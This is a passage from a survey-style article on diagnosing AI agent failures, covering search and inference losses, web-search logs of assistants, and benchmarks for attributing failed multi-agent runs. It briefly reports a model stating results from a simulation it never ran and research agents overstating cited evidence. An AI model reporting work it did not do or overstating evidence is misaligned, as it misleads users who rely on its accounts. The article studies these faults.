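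The parameters have to be interpreted together, however. A larger *m* need not produce better draws if the evidence scores it multiplies are small, and gpt-oss-20b's stubborn memory kept its scores small. Its *m* was 2.04 at low effort and 0.45 at high effort, but those values alone don't show that its draws followed the evidence more closely at low effort. Guiomar and colleagues also warn that β is hard to estimate for agents that choose almost at random.

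A low κ is also ambiguous. The agent may know the most probable button but fail to name it, which is a fault in choosing, or it may make random slips while adding up the evidence. Either fault would make its answers follow the evidence loosely. The model has no separate term for such slips, so they would probably lower κ. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) takes a related approach with three small models. It fits a single forgetting rate to their predictions, then measures the error that forgetting can't explain.

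The fitted model predicted new choices better than each agent's overall button frequencies did, for all 38 agents, including the people and the optimal player. Simulated games reproduced the agents' inference losses closely, with a correlation of 0.95, and their sampling losses less closely, with a correlation of 0.75. The team has begun looking for traces of these variables in the activations of gpt-oss-20b.

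### Replacing one stage at a time

The two losses come from a general diagnostic method that replaces one stage of a decision with an ideal version, leaves the rest alone and measures the improvement. The size of each loss depends on which stage is replaced first. Suppose the invented agent with 50% success receives the optimal player's draws but still answers in its own way. If it uses evidence poorly, it might improve only to 52%. Its sampling loss would then be 2 points instead of 6, and its inference loss 16 instead of 12. An agent that answers at random would have no sampling loss when sampling is replaced first, because better evidence can't help it.

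Either order is valid. Guiomar and colleagues measure how much a perfect reasoner would gain from better evidence, while the reverse order measures how much the agent would gain with its current reasoning. Someone who can improve only the search needs the second measurement. This requires new runs, because the agent has to answer from draws it did not make.

A study of the board game Battleship shows how small that second number can be. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) had language models look for hidden ships by firing up to 40 shots and asking up to 15 yes-or-no questions. They could replace a model's questions with the most informative of several it had proposed, replace its shots with the most probable hit, and replace its decision about whether to ask or shoot. They scored play from 0 to 1, counting both wasted shots and missed ships.

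On their own, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.37 and GPT-4o scored 0.45. Better questions alone added only 0.02 to 0.03, although 18.5% of Llama's own questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could not have produced new information. Replacing all three parts raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.78. Grand and colleagues suggest that weaker models may be unable to turn good information into accurate shots. Someone who replaced only the questions might have concluded that the models' own questions had little wrong with them. GPT-5 gained little from better questions or better shots, probably because it already chose both well.

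Sampling loss is also a flawed measure of search because it partly reflects poor integration. Agents use their beliefs to choose their draws, so an agent with a faulty memory will press the wrong buttons even if it follows the right rule for drawing. When Guiomar and colleagues gave an otherwise optimal player a stubborn or forgetful memory, inference loss rose by 17 to 21 points and sampling loss by 3 to 4. Across the real models, memory explained 27% of the variation in sampling loss, while *m* explained only 8%.

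The game could display the correct probabilities before every draw to separate these two causes. If the draws improve, the agent's beliefs were at fault, and if they don't, the problem is how it chooses what to look at. Showing probabilities could also change how an agent approaches the task, so a control run would have to display something equally prominent but uninformative.

An agent that presses a blocked button learns nothing in that round, so these invalid draws also add to sampling loss. The screen shown to people did not allow such presses. In games without invalid draws, higher effort still reduced inference loss by 10.4 points and sampling loss by only 3.9.

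The February version used a reference player trained by reinforcement learning, which was only close to optimal. This understated every player's sampling loss by the same amount, so it didn't affect comparisons between agents. The current version calculates the optimum exactly. Pressing the most probable button is not optimal in every version of the game, but it fell short by at most 0.23 points in the other settings the team checked.

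The game fixes the number of draws, so it does not test when an agent would stop searching. An agent that would stop too early in ordinary use cannot make that mistake here.

### When searching also earns rewards

Most earlier research on exploration uses bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and tries to earn as much as possible. Each choice both earns a reward and provides information, which makes faults harder to locate. Suppose one option has averaged 60 points over 20 tries and another 55 points over two. A player who picks the second may be sensibly testing an uncertain option, or may have misjudged which one gives more points.

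Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, separated these explanations statistically. They fitted a score for each option that combines four influences:

score = consistency × (estimated reward + curiosity × uncertainty + habit, if it was the last choice)

Low consistency means random exploration, in which choices vary regardless of what the player still needs to learn, while high curiosity means directed exploration, in which the player seeks out uncertain options. One choice can't distinguish them, but over many choices a curious player picks uncertain options more often than a merely inconsistent one does.

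When there were two options with fixed average rewards, models that reasoned explored much as people did, in both kinds of exploration. In a harder task, the average rewards of four options drifted over 300 rounds, so an option that was poor earlier could become the best. The models were worse than people at directed exploration in this task, but in some conditions their rewards fell short of the best available by about as much as people's did. As in the basket game, comparing earnings alone would miss the difference in how they searched.

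The separation depends on the fitted formula being roughly right, including its account of how a player estimates rewards. In the button game, draws earn nothing, so the researchers can calculate the two losses without such a formula. But unrewarded draws also make the game less like real work, where an agent may have to choose between using a supplier it knows and trying a new one.

### Newer models and tasks without an answer key

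The models in the button game date from 2025 or earlier. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) applies the same idea to newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In its ProteinWorld task, an agent uses up to six experiments to identify which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to. One ideal reasoner, the passive oracle, updates its beliefs using the evidence the agent gathered, while a second, the active oracle, also chooses its own experiments.

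Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was at least 30 points lower than the active oracle's. With reasoning, their beliefs nearly matched those of the passive oracle, and the largest Gemma model also equalled the active oracle. The evidence that model gathered can't have been much worse than ideal, so the sampling gap from the button game doesn't occur in every case. This may be because the model is newer, or because the task left less room for choosing badly, since the prompt stated every probability and offered only six kinds of experiment.

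A harder version required probabilities that have no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but it could not run code and reported results from a simulation it had never run. More reasoning had not fixed this failure, but when the model could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the active oracle. Problems that are not visible in short tasks may also reappear in long ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updating was close to Bayesian early in strategic games and deteriorated as the games went on.

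Search remains difficult when measurements are noisy. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of simulated laboratory tests to divide between new candidates and repeat tests of promising ones. Three models spent most of the budget on repeats. On artificially generated data, another relied too heavily on single readings, and all five made worse final picks than a basic scripted strategy. The researchers then gave the models a list of untried candidates. The models that had repeated too many tests repeated fewer, and two of them made much better picks on real protein data. This suggests they had repeated tests at least partly because they lacked ideas about what to test next, which a sampling loss alone would not have shown.

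All of these tasks have a known best answer, which open-ended work usually lacks. A rougher split is still possible if someone can check whether a solution works. *SciNav* (2026), a study of an agent that writes scientific code, examined a random sample of failed tasks. In 16 of the failures (84.2%), the agent never produced a working solution, and in the other 3 (15.8%) it produced one but submitted something else. With every earlier step unchanged, a perfect final selection would have fixed only those 3. The sample is small, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The larger group also combines every fault before the final selection, from misreading the task to faulty programming.

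When nobody can calculate the best search strategy, a simple one can serve as a minimum standard. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that models consistently did worse than basic programs that first explore and then concentrate on the best option found. An agent that does worse than such a program must have searched or chosen badly, but meeting this standard is not enough to show that an agent did well.

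Another approach checks whether an agent's beliefs are consistent with each other. Filbry and colleagues did this with an animal guessing game, in which nobody could list every animal or write down the correct probabilities. They asked each model how well every candidate animal fitted each answer separately, combined those judgments with Bayes' rule and compared the result with the model's overall beliefs. With reasoning, the largest Gemma model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. A consistent model combines its beliefs correctly, though its beliefs about animals may still be wrong.

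Another test is to look for predictable changes of mind. An agent that is 60% sure of something and expects to be 70% sure after the next experiment should already be 70% sure. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests for this by comparing how far an agent's beliefs move to how much uncertainty the new data remove. For an ideal reasoner, the two are equal on average. The models' beliefs moved too far, which means they overreacted to new results. The test requires a record of the agent's beliefs after each experiment, but not the correct answer.

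## Search records from web assistants in everyday use

In a laboratory task, the experimenter chooses which information to hide and records every lookup. An assistant such as ChatGPT works under similar conditions on the web, though no experimenter sets them up. The assistant has to search before it can see what a page currently contains, and the company that runs it usually logs the search.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, obtained such logs for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and 613 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific used this right to request their chat histories, which they donated to the researchers. The histories contain 171,264 conversations, including the users' prompts, the search results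 and the pages each reply cited. Most also include the wording of the search queries, but DeepSeek's do not.

People ask different assistants different things, so the team also ran a controlled comparison. They sent 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT histories to one model from each company through its API. Half of these messages had originally led to a search.

The study follows a search from the decision to look something up to the finished answer, but it has no measure of which pages the assistant opened. A separate study of research agents provides one. Together they cover five parts of the process:

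| Part | Stage | Fault the record can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to search | framing, searching | no search | whether a search would have helped |
| What to query | framing, searching | narrow or repeated queries | why the assistant chose those words |
| What comes back | searching (harness) | a missing source | whether another query would have found it |
| What it opens | searching | unopened pages, early stopping | which passages it used |
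| What reaches the answer | integrating, choosing, executing | retrieved evidence left out | at which of these stages it dropped out |

Monitoring has no row of its own because a search that checks a draft answer looks like any other search.

### From the question to the search results

These are the main figures from everyday use. The last three rows cover only replies that involved a search.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
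|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 310 | 102 | 100 | 101 |
| Replies that used web search | 6.1% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Queries per prompt | 3.1 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Results per prompt | 43 | 17 | 41 | 14 |
| Share of results cited | 13.3% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 34.1% |

GPT-5.3-chat ran searches for 140 of the 1,000 shared messages, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Instructions in the harness explain some of this variation. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it ran searches for 478 messages instead of 634. This was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the difference between those two comes from the models.

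To find out whether the searches helped, the team had each model answer the messages on which it had searched again, this time with search off. A language model then graded the factual accuracy of both replies from 1 to 5. Searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50 but lowered Claude's from 3.41 to 3.29. The grader came within one point of the typical human score on only 67% of 30 test replies, so the grades are rough and Claude's small drop may mean little.

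This comparison can reveal unnecessary searches but not missing ones. Replies for which the models chose not to search scored even higher, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, but those questions may have been easier. To see what a search would have added, someone would have to make the models search on those questions too.

Search queries show what the agent was looking for, which an information board does not record. If the valve manufacturer's agent sends five queries about prices and none about certificates, we can see that its search is too narrow before it opens any results. The order of the queries is less useful than the order of openings on a board, because ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often send several queries at once.

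An assistant can choose only from what its search engine returns, unlike a participant at an information board, who can open any cell. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's results but never appeared in Claude's. If Claude's answer leaves out a useful Reddit thread, the fault is in the search stage, but a better model would not fix it.

The controlled comparison is also limited because a model may search differently through a programming interface than in the product the public uses. Through the interfaces, Grok and DeepSeek sent only one query at a time, and Grok cited 25.5% of its results instead of 1.8%. The model versions also differed, so the harness may not explain the whole change.

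### Pages opened and pages cited

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) checked whether agents had opened the pages they cited in research reports. On 65 questions, OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, but Anthropic's search tool returns encrypted page content, so Claude may have read much more than the record shows. QUEST, an open research agent, opened 74%, but a second model reads each page and passes QUEST only an extract. Gemini Deep Research provides no record of its browsing.

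An agent that hasn't opened a page can easily miss the qualifications in it. The researchers graded how far each report's conclusions went beyond the cited documents, a fault they call smoothing. They then had the models write the reports again, giving them the full text of those documents, instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence, or both.

| Share of conclusions that clearly overstated the evidence | Luna 5.6 | Sonnet 5 |
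|---|---|---|
| Original search | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions added | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents supplied | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Supplying the documents helped only a little, so unopened pages were not the only problem. The models were also using evidence badly or had misunderstood how cautious a report should be. The instructions worked best when the models had the evidence they needed to follow them.

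Citations also don't reliably show which pages an assistant used. Amani and colleagues split replies into single claims and compared each with the text of the pages. The citation attached to a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims matched only pages that the search returned but the reply did not cite. Those claims may have come from the uncited pages or from the assistant's training.

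### Stopping early and leaving evidence out

Only someone who knows what a longer search would have found, such as the designer of a simulated shop, can say that an agent stopped too early. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 of the hardest tasks at high reasoning effort. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of products and bought an acceptable product although a better one was listed further down.

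The stopping point does not show why an agent stopped. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave small models a source that kept failing and told them how many actions they had. Their answers tended to come at the deadline, whether that was 8 actions or 16. A test with only one deadline could have suggested that the models stopped because they had seen enough useless results.

To tell whether an agent failed to find evidence or failed to use it, researchers must also know which documents contain the answer. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 830 questions about a fixed collection of roughly 100,000 documents, which people had labelled for relevance. They called a failure a retrieval gap if the agent had retrieved no document sufficient for the answer, and a utilisation gap if it had retrieved one.

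Retrieval gaps made up 52–64% of the errors for five of the six agents and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. Kimi's accuracy was almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's (69.2% and 68.6%), but most of Kimi's errors were utilisation gaps, while most of DeepSeek's were retrieval gaps. The number of searches was a poor predictor of accuracy. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question and answered 74.1% correctly, while gpt-oss-120b made 33 and answered 38.0% correctly.

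This split resembles the one between sampling loss and inference loss, but its boundary is less clear. A document counts as retrieved once it appears in the search results, even if the agent saw only a snippet. The agents opened a median of one to three documents per question, so some utilisation gaps may be failures to open the right page.

Everyday chat histories have no relevance labels or known best answer. When an assistant stops searching after one query, it may have stopped too soon or found what it needed.

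### When one lookup returns a whole page

Each opening on an information board reveals one fact, but a fetched page can give the model thousands of words at once, so the record doesn't show which of them mattered.

Suppose Alder and Birch each publish their price, delivery, safety and warranty scores on a single page. With closed boxes, the buyer's five strategies required opening between two and eight boxes and searched the table in different ways. On the web, all five need both pages, so they would leave the same record of two fetches. The agent would make all its comparisons between attributes after the second fetch.

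Alder's audit report raises the same problem. If the agent fetches the whole document, the record is identical whether the agent noticed the lapsed certificate on page four or overlooked it. An opened report is therefore even weaker evidence than an opened box, though an unopened one still rules out some explanations.

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million requests to a search service for research agents. Records of human searches include clicks, which show roughly what people found useful, but agents leave no clicks. The team checked whether new words in an agent's queries had appeared in the text it had already retrieved, and found that 54% had. If the valve agent fetches Alder's report and then searches for the certificate number printed on page four, it almost certainly read that page. A common word such as "delivery" would be much weaker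 evidence. The method also misses any fact that ends the search, because the agent makes no further queries.

A fetch may not deliver the whole page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) planted unguessable codes at different depths in test pages and asked assistants to repeat them. The search service from xAI, the maker of Grok, read only the first 0.5 megabytes of a page. Services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also answered some users from copies of pages they had fetched for other users. A supplier whose server log shows no visit therefore can't conclude that the assistant never read its page.

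### Making the lookups smaller

One remedy is to give agents tools that return less text. In *Fetch-then-Explore*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built tools that save a fetched page to a file without showing it to the agent. To see the text, the agent must either search the file for a word or phrase, which returns the matching lines and a few around them, or request up to 200 lines at a time. The log shows which lines the model received and often what it was looking for. For example, a search of Alder's report for "certificate" suggests that the agent at least considered checking the certificate.

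The tools also change how agents search. The researchers compared them with a more common arrangement, in which opening a page returns a summary written by another model. Here are the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that required filling in large tables from the web:

| | Page summaries | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per task | 50.4 | 36.0 |
| Pages the agent returned to later | 6% | 76% |
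| Score for correct table rows | 51.5 | 51.4 |

The scores are nearly equal, but the agent worked very differently. On another set of questions, which each depended on one obscure fact, saved pages raised its accuracy from 64.0% to 70.5%. These tools are therefore not a neutral way to observe an agent that normally reads summaries, because they change how it works, just as closed boxes make people search more systematically. This is not a problem if the agent has the same tools in ordinary use.

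Tools could go further and return one field at a time, such as the certificate status of a named supplier. This would restore something close to an information board, but somebody has to choose the fields. A field called "certificate status" reminds the agent to check certificates, which could hide the framing fault the manufacturer wants to find. Each extra call also takes time and may lead the agent to stop sooner.

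Even with smaller lookups, the search records would not show what the agent did with the facts. In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) gave trading agents 19 narrow tools and logged every call, but the agents still often made investments that did not follow their own stated analysis.

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved complete searches by GPT-5.4, changed one thing in the saved record and had the model rewrite only the final answer. In the original answers, the model cited 85% of documents listed first and 43% of those listed fifth. But moving a document above a matched competitor raised its chance of being cited by only about 8 percentage points, and did not raise it in a second sample. The original gap was probably larger because better documents tended to be listed first.

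The manufacturer could use this method to test whether its agent used the audit report. It would change "lapsed" to "valid" in the saved text and see whether the agent became more likely to order from Alder. It would need to run each version more than once, because 15% of GPT-5.4's decisions about whether to cite a document changed when it answered again from identical text.

That variation makes single cases hard to interpret. For one question in *ProvenAI* (2026), the researchers removed ten retrieved documents one at a time. Removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations, while removing one cited document had little effect. Some of those changes could be due to chance. Removal can also understate a document's importance, because if two pages contain the same fact, deleting one may change nothing.

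### Acquiring, transforming and probing

Looking things up is only one way to prepare for a decision. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes three ways an agent can improve its evidence. It can acquire evidence it lacks, transform evidence it has into a more useful form, or probe a system to produce evidence that doesn't yet exist. The paper builds on a distinction the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio made in 1994 between actions that improve a person's information and actions that directly advance the task.

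| | What the valve agent might do | What a count of lookups would show |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | open Alder's audit report | one more lookup |
| Transforming | convert three quotations to a price per delivered valve and sort them | nothing |
| Probing | request a quotation for 600 valves to see whether the delivery date slips | at most one more lookup |

A count of lookups therefore does not show whether an agent did any transforming. Two agents may open the same nine documents, but one converts the prices to a common basis while the other tries to compare quotes that include different delivery charges. The second agent searched well enough but fails at integrating. A full log might contain the converted prices if the agent wrote them down or calculated them with a tool.

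Probing leaves a trace, but counting requests doesn't reveal its purpose. The request for 600 valves is informative only when compared with the earlier, otherwise identical request for 500. Someone who only counts requests would see a repeated lookup and might call it wasteful.

Liu and colleagues argue, without an experiment, that agents' records should include the decision at hand, the evidence before and after each action, and the change the agent expected. The agent itself would have to report the expected change, whereas lookups are appealing because they don't require anyone to trust the agent's own account.

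They also propose a test that depends less on what the agent reports. One version of a task would tell the agent which action to take to improve its evidence, and another would offer the same action without saying when to use it. If the valve agent converts the quotations correctly when told to but never does so otherwise, it can make the comparison but doesn't recognise when it needs one.

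## Finding the decisive step in a failed agent's transcript

A full log contains much of what a search record leaves out, including the agent's written reasoning, its messages to other agents and the exact contents of every tool call. Finding the fault is still hard because a log can run to more than a hundred steps, and some of the mistakes in it may not have contributed to the bad result.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs. For each log, a language model has to name the decisive step and the agent that took it.

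### Building the benchmark

The runs come from 127 systems in which several agents take turns working on a question, often by searching the web or reading files. A program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for each of 126 questions, and these teams' logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, including one that browses the web and an orchestrator that directs the rest. The Magentic-One logs have between 5 and 130 steps, so "the long logs" below refers to them, although a few are short.

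Three experts divided the logs among themselves and recorded which agent was at fault, at which step, and why. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed, then checked one another's labels. Labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The experts sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used, because the log alone did not show whether a missing fact had been on the page.

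Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of getting the answer from GPT-4o:

- *Whole log*: the model reads everything and names the agent and the step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *Halving*: the model decides which half of the log contains the decisive error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

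A model that reads the log step by step has to judge each step before it knows whether a later one corrected the mistake. If it instead repeatedly halves the log, it can't recover from choosing the wrong half. If it chooses the correct half 80% of the time, it will find the decisive step in 41% of 16-step logs, which need four choices, and in 21% of 128-step logs, which need seven.

These were the scores when the model did not know the correct answer to the original question:

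| GPT-4o in 2025 | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On short logs, all three methods found the decisive step less often than guessing would. Giving the model the correct answer raised the step-by-step score to 25.5% but did not help when the model read the whole log at once.

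A near miss can help someone who will read that part of the log anyway. On long logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time, compared with 34% for reading step by step. The methods were better at describing many failures together than at explaining a single failure. All three correctly identified the agent that most often caused Magentic-One to fail.

### Current scores

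Zheng and colleagues have since run the test with newer models.

| | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

These models find the decisive step in roughly half of the short logs and in a quarter to two fifths of the long ones. The percentages all match whole numbers of logs if the test used 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark. In that case, a score of 51% on short logs is 32 out of 63, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 63%. The best score on long logs is 11 out of 28, with an interval of about 24% to 58%. The best and worst models differ by only four of the long logs, so the table can't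 be used to rank them.

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to attribute to the test's small size, at least on short logs. But the labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

Agent accuracy is higher than step accuracy because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from. It may also overstate how well the models locate errors. Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made more of the decisive errors than any other agent, so a judge that usually names that agent will often be right without having found the error.

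A better procedure can improve accuracy as much as a better model. Using GPT-4o, the model from the original study, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reached 50.0% accuracy on all the short logs and 32.8% on all the long ones in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their procedure starts where the failure becomes visible and works back through the steps that supplied the information. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same thing without progress. From these searches it selects up to four candidate steps, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed.

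The tracing matters most, since accuracy on long logs fell to 1.7% with only the search for loops. But the procedure also includes rules about whom to blame, for instance when one agent writes a bad plan and another carries it out, so some of the gain may come from matching the labellers' conventions.

Training a network specifically to attribute failures can also help. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) did this in *ASCon*. On a different benchmark, their network found the faulty step in 63% of logs, compared with 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

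### Two definitions of the decisive step

All these scores depend on the definition of the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues define it as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure is inevitable.

Suppose the valve manufacturer replaces its single agent with a team of four, and the team again orders from Alder, whose certificate has lapsed:

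| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | asks the reader whether Alder's certificate is valid |
| 2 | Reader | answers that it is, without opening the audit report |
| 3 | Planner | compares the offers and proposes Alder |
| 4 | Checker | approves Alder without opening the report, although its job is to verify every condition |
| 5 | Buyer | copies the approved supplier into the order form and sends it |

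If the reader had opened the report at step 2, the planner would have proposed Birch. Correcting step 4 would also have saved the order, but step 2 is decisive under the correction definition because it comes first. Under the inevitability definition, step 4 is decisive because the checker could still have caught the error until then, and no one was assigned to look for it afterwards.

So the two definitions place the failure at different stages. The reader failed at searching and the checker at monitoring. In general, the correction definition tends to pick out the stage where an error began, and the inevitability definition the stage that should have caught it. The manufacturer probably needs to know about both failures, because a checker that approves orders unread will let other errors through, and a reader that invents certificates will keep producing errors for the checker to catch.

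Inevitability is hard to apply literally. The buyer is also a language model, and it might conceivably have opened the audit report at step 5 and refused to place the order. On a strict reading, failure was not inevitable until the order went out. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a chance to recover only if some component was responsible for taking it. The label then depends on what each component was supposed to check, and the system's designers may never have decided that.

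The correction definition does not specify what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are also adjusted to be correct, whereas Liao and colleagues let the rest of the run unfold. Suppose the buyer in the example also types the wrong supplier number, whichever supplier the checker approves. Correcting only the reader leads to a failed order for Birch, and correcting only the buyer leads to a successful order for the wrong firm. No single correction makes the run succeed if the later steps are left to unfold, so there is no decisive step, but step 2 is still decisive if the later actions are made correct too.

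The Who&When labels record what experts thought would have happened in such cases, and nobody reran the systems to check. Reruns would not give a simple yes or no, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Correcting step 2 might save seven runs out of ten and correcting step 4 might save nine, and someone would have to decide how many are enough to call a step decisive.

Experts also disagree about where a run went wrong. Chen and colleagues found that, before any discussion, their labellers' agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the answers these benchmarks mark wrong may therefore be ones that a second expert would have agreed with.

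### Logs that leave out what the agent saw

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this omission makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They built their own benchmark from 220 failed runs of three systems and recorded the complete input to every step.

| Average accuracy | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
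| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full logs | 66% | 30% |
| Full logs, with reruns from suspected steps | 67% | 33% |

A full log, unlike a log of outputs, can help separate a fault in the model from one in the harness. If the harness cuts Alder's audit report off after page three, the reader may honestly state that the report mentions no problem. This looks like carelessness in a log of outputs, but the full log shows that the model never received page four.

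Even with full logs, judges often missed early mistakes. For Magentic-One, they identified 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A poor plan or a wrong assumption can look reasonable until something later goes wrong. Framing faults are probably among these early mistakes, so a model that reads logs may be worst at finding the faults that affect the largest number of later steps.

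### Probing and grafting the judge

A judge could name the wrong step because it fails to detect the right one, or because it detects the right one but outputs another. Zheng and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes in seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Each model read a transcript while the researchers recorded its activations at the end of every step. Using labelled logs, they trained a probe that gives each step a score:

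score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations for the step, rescaled to similar ranges, and the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe's prediction is the step with the highest score. Because each log has only one decisive step, that step counts for more in training. With nine-step logs, it counts eight times as much as any other step.

| Step accuracy across the seven models | Short logs | Long logs |
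|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

The probes beat the models' own answers in every case. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The best probes scored almost as well as much larger models.

The evidence does not fully support that name. Decisive errors are not spread evenly over a run, and Chen and colleagues found them concentrated in Magentic-One's early steps. Because the probes were trained on labelled logs, they could have learned such patterns. A probe could then beat a prompted model by picking up a step's position or its agent's name from the activations, which would not show that the model had recognised a mistake. A useful control would be a classifier given only the position and the agent's name. If it scored nearly as well, the activations would have added little.

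Grafting tries to get the information into the model's answer. It uses attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of a text the model draws on at a given point. The method has three parts:

1. Using labelled logs, find up to five *locator heads*. These are heads that attend most to the decisive step when the model is about to answer.
2. Find up to five *writer heads*, which contribute most to the step number the model produces, whether or not that number is right.
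3. On a new log, let the locator heads vote. Take the step that gets the most votes and add a direction to the writer heads' activity that makes its number more likely as the answer.

Suppose a model is about to answer "2", while its five locator heads attend most to steps 7, 7, 3, 7 and 9. Step 7 gets the most votes, so the graft pushes the writer heads towards "7". This requires no label for the new log, although choosing the locator heads required labels for earlier logs.

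Grafting improved on the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and log length, in one case by a single log. This shows that the chosen heads attend to the labelled step more often than the model names it. But a strong enough push would make the model output whichever answer won the vote, even one that came from outside the model. The improvement therefore does not establish that the model had located the error but failed to report it.

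These activations come from the model reading the log, so they are not evidence about what happened inside the agent that failed. That evidence would require probes on the agent as it acts.

### Scoring a log against a rubric

Searching for one decisive step is a limited way to study stages because it applies only to failed runs and locates a fault without identifying its type. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a method that avoids both limitations. GPT-5 read each log without knowing how the run had ended and decided whether the agent had violated each of six rules.

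The main test used 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. The stages in this table approximately match the rubric's categories.

| Rule | Nearest stage | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions fit the user's goal | framing | 63% | 42% |
| Agent follows a coherent plan | several | 21% | 13% |
| Agent picks suitable tools | searching, executing | 26% | 29% |
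| Agent keeps track of the facts | integrating | 53% | 19% |
| Agent calls tools correctly | executing | 32% | 45% |
| Agent notices and repairs errors | monitoring | 68% | 68% |

Inconsistent state tracking, in which the agent loses track of facts or works with outdated ones, was most strongly linked with failure. The valve agent would commit this violation if it noted a delivery deadline of 1 March and later accepted a supplier because the supplier could deliver by 10 March. Runs with this violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

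These percentages correspond to 16 runs with a violation, of which 6 succeeded, and 34 without, of which 25 succeeded. That is 31 successes, but the study's summary of the same benchmark lists 28, so a few runs may be recorded with the wrong outcome. On these figures, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The researchers examined six rules, so one result of that size is only suggestive.

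Chaduvula and colleagues write that inconsistent tracking reduces the probability of success by 49%, but their data show only an association. Complicated bookings could explain it, because they give an agent more facts to lose track of and more ways to fail for other reasons. A test for a cause would correct the agent's record of the facts mid-run and measure whether the agent then succeeds more often.

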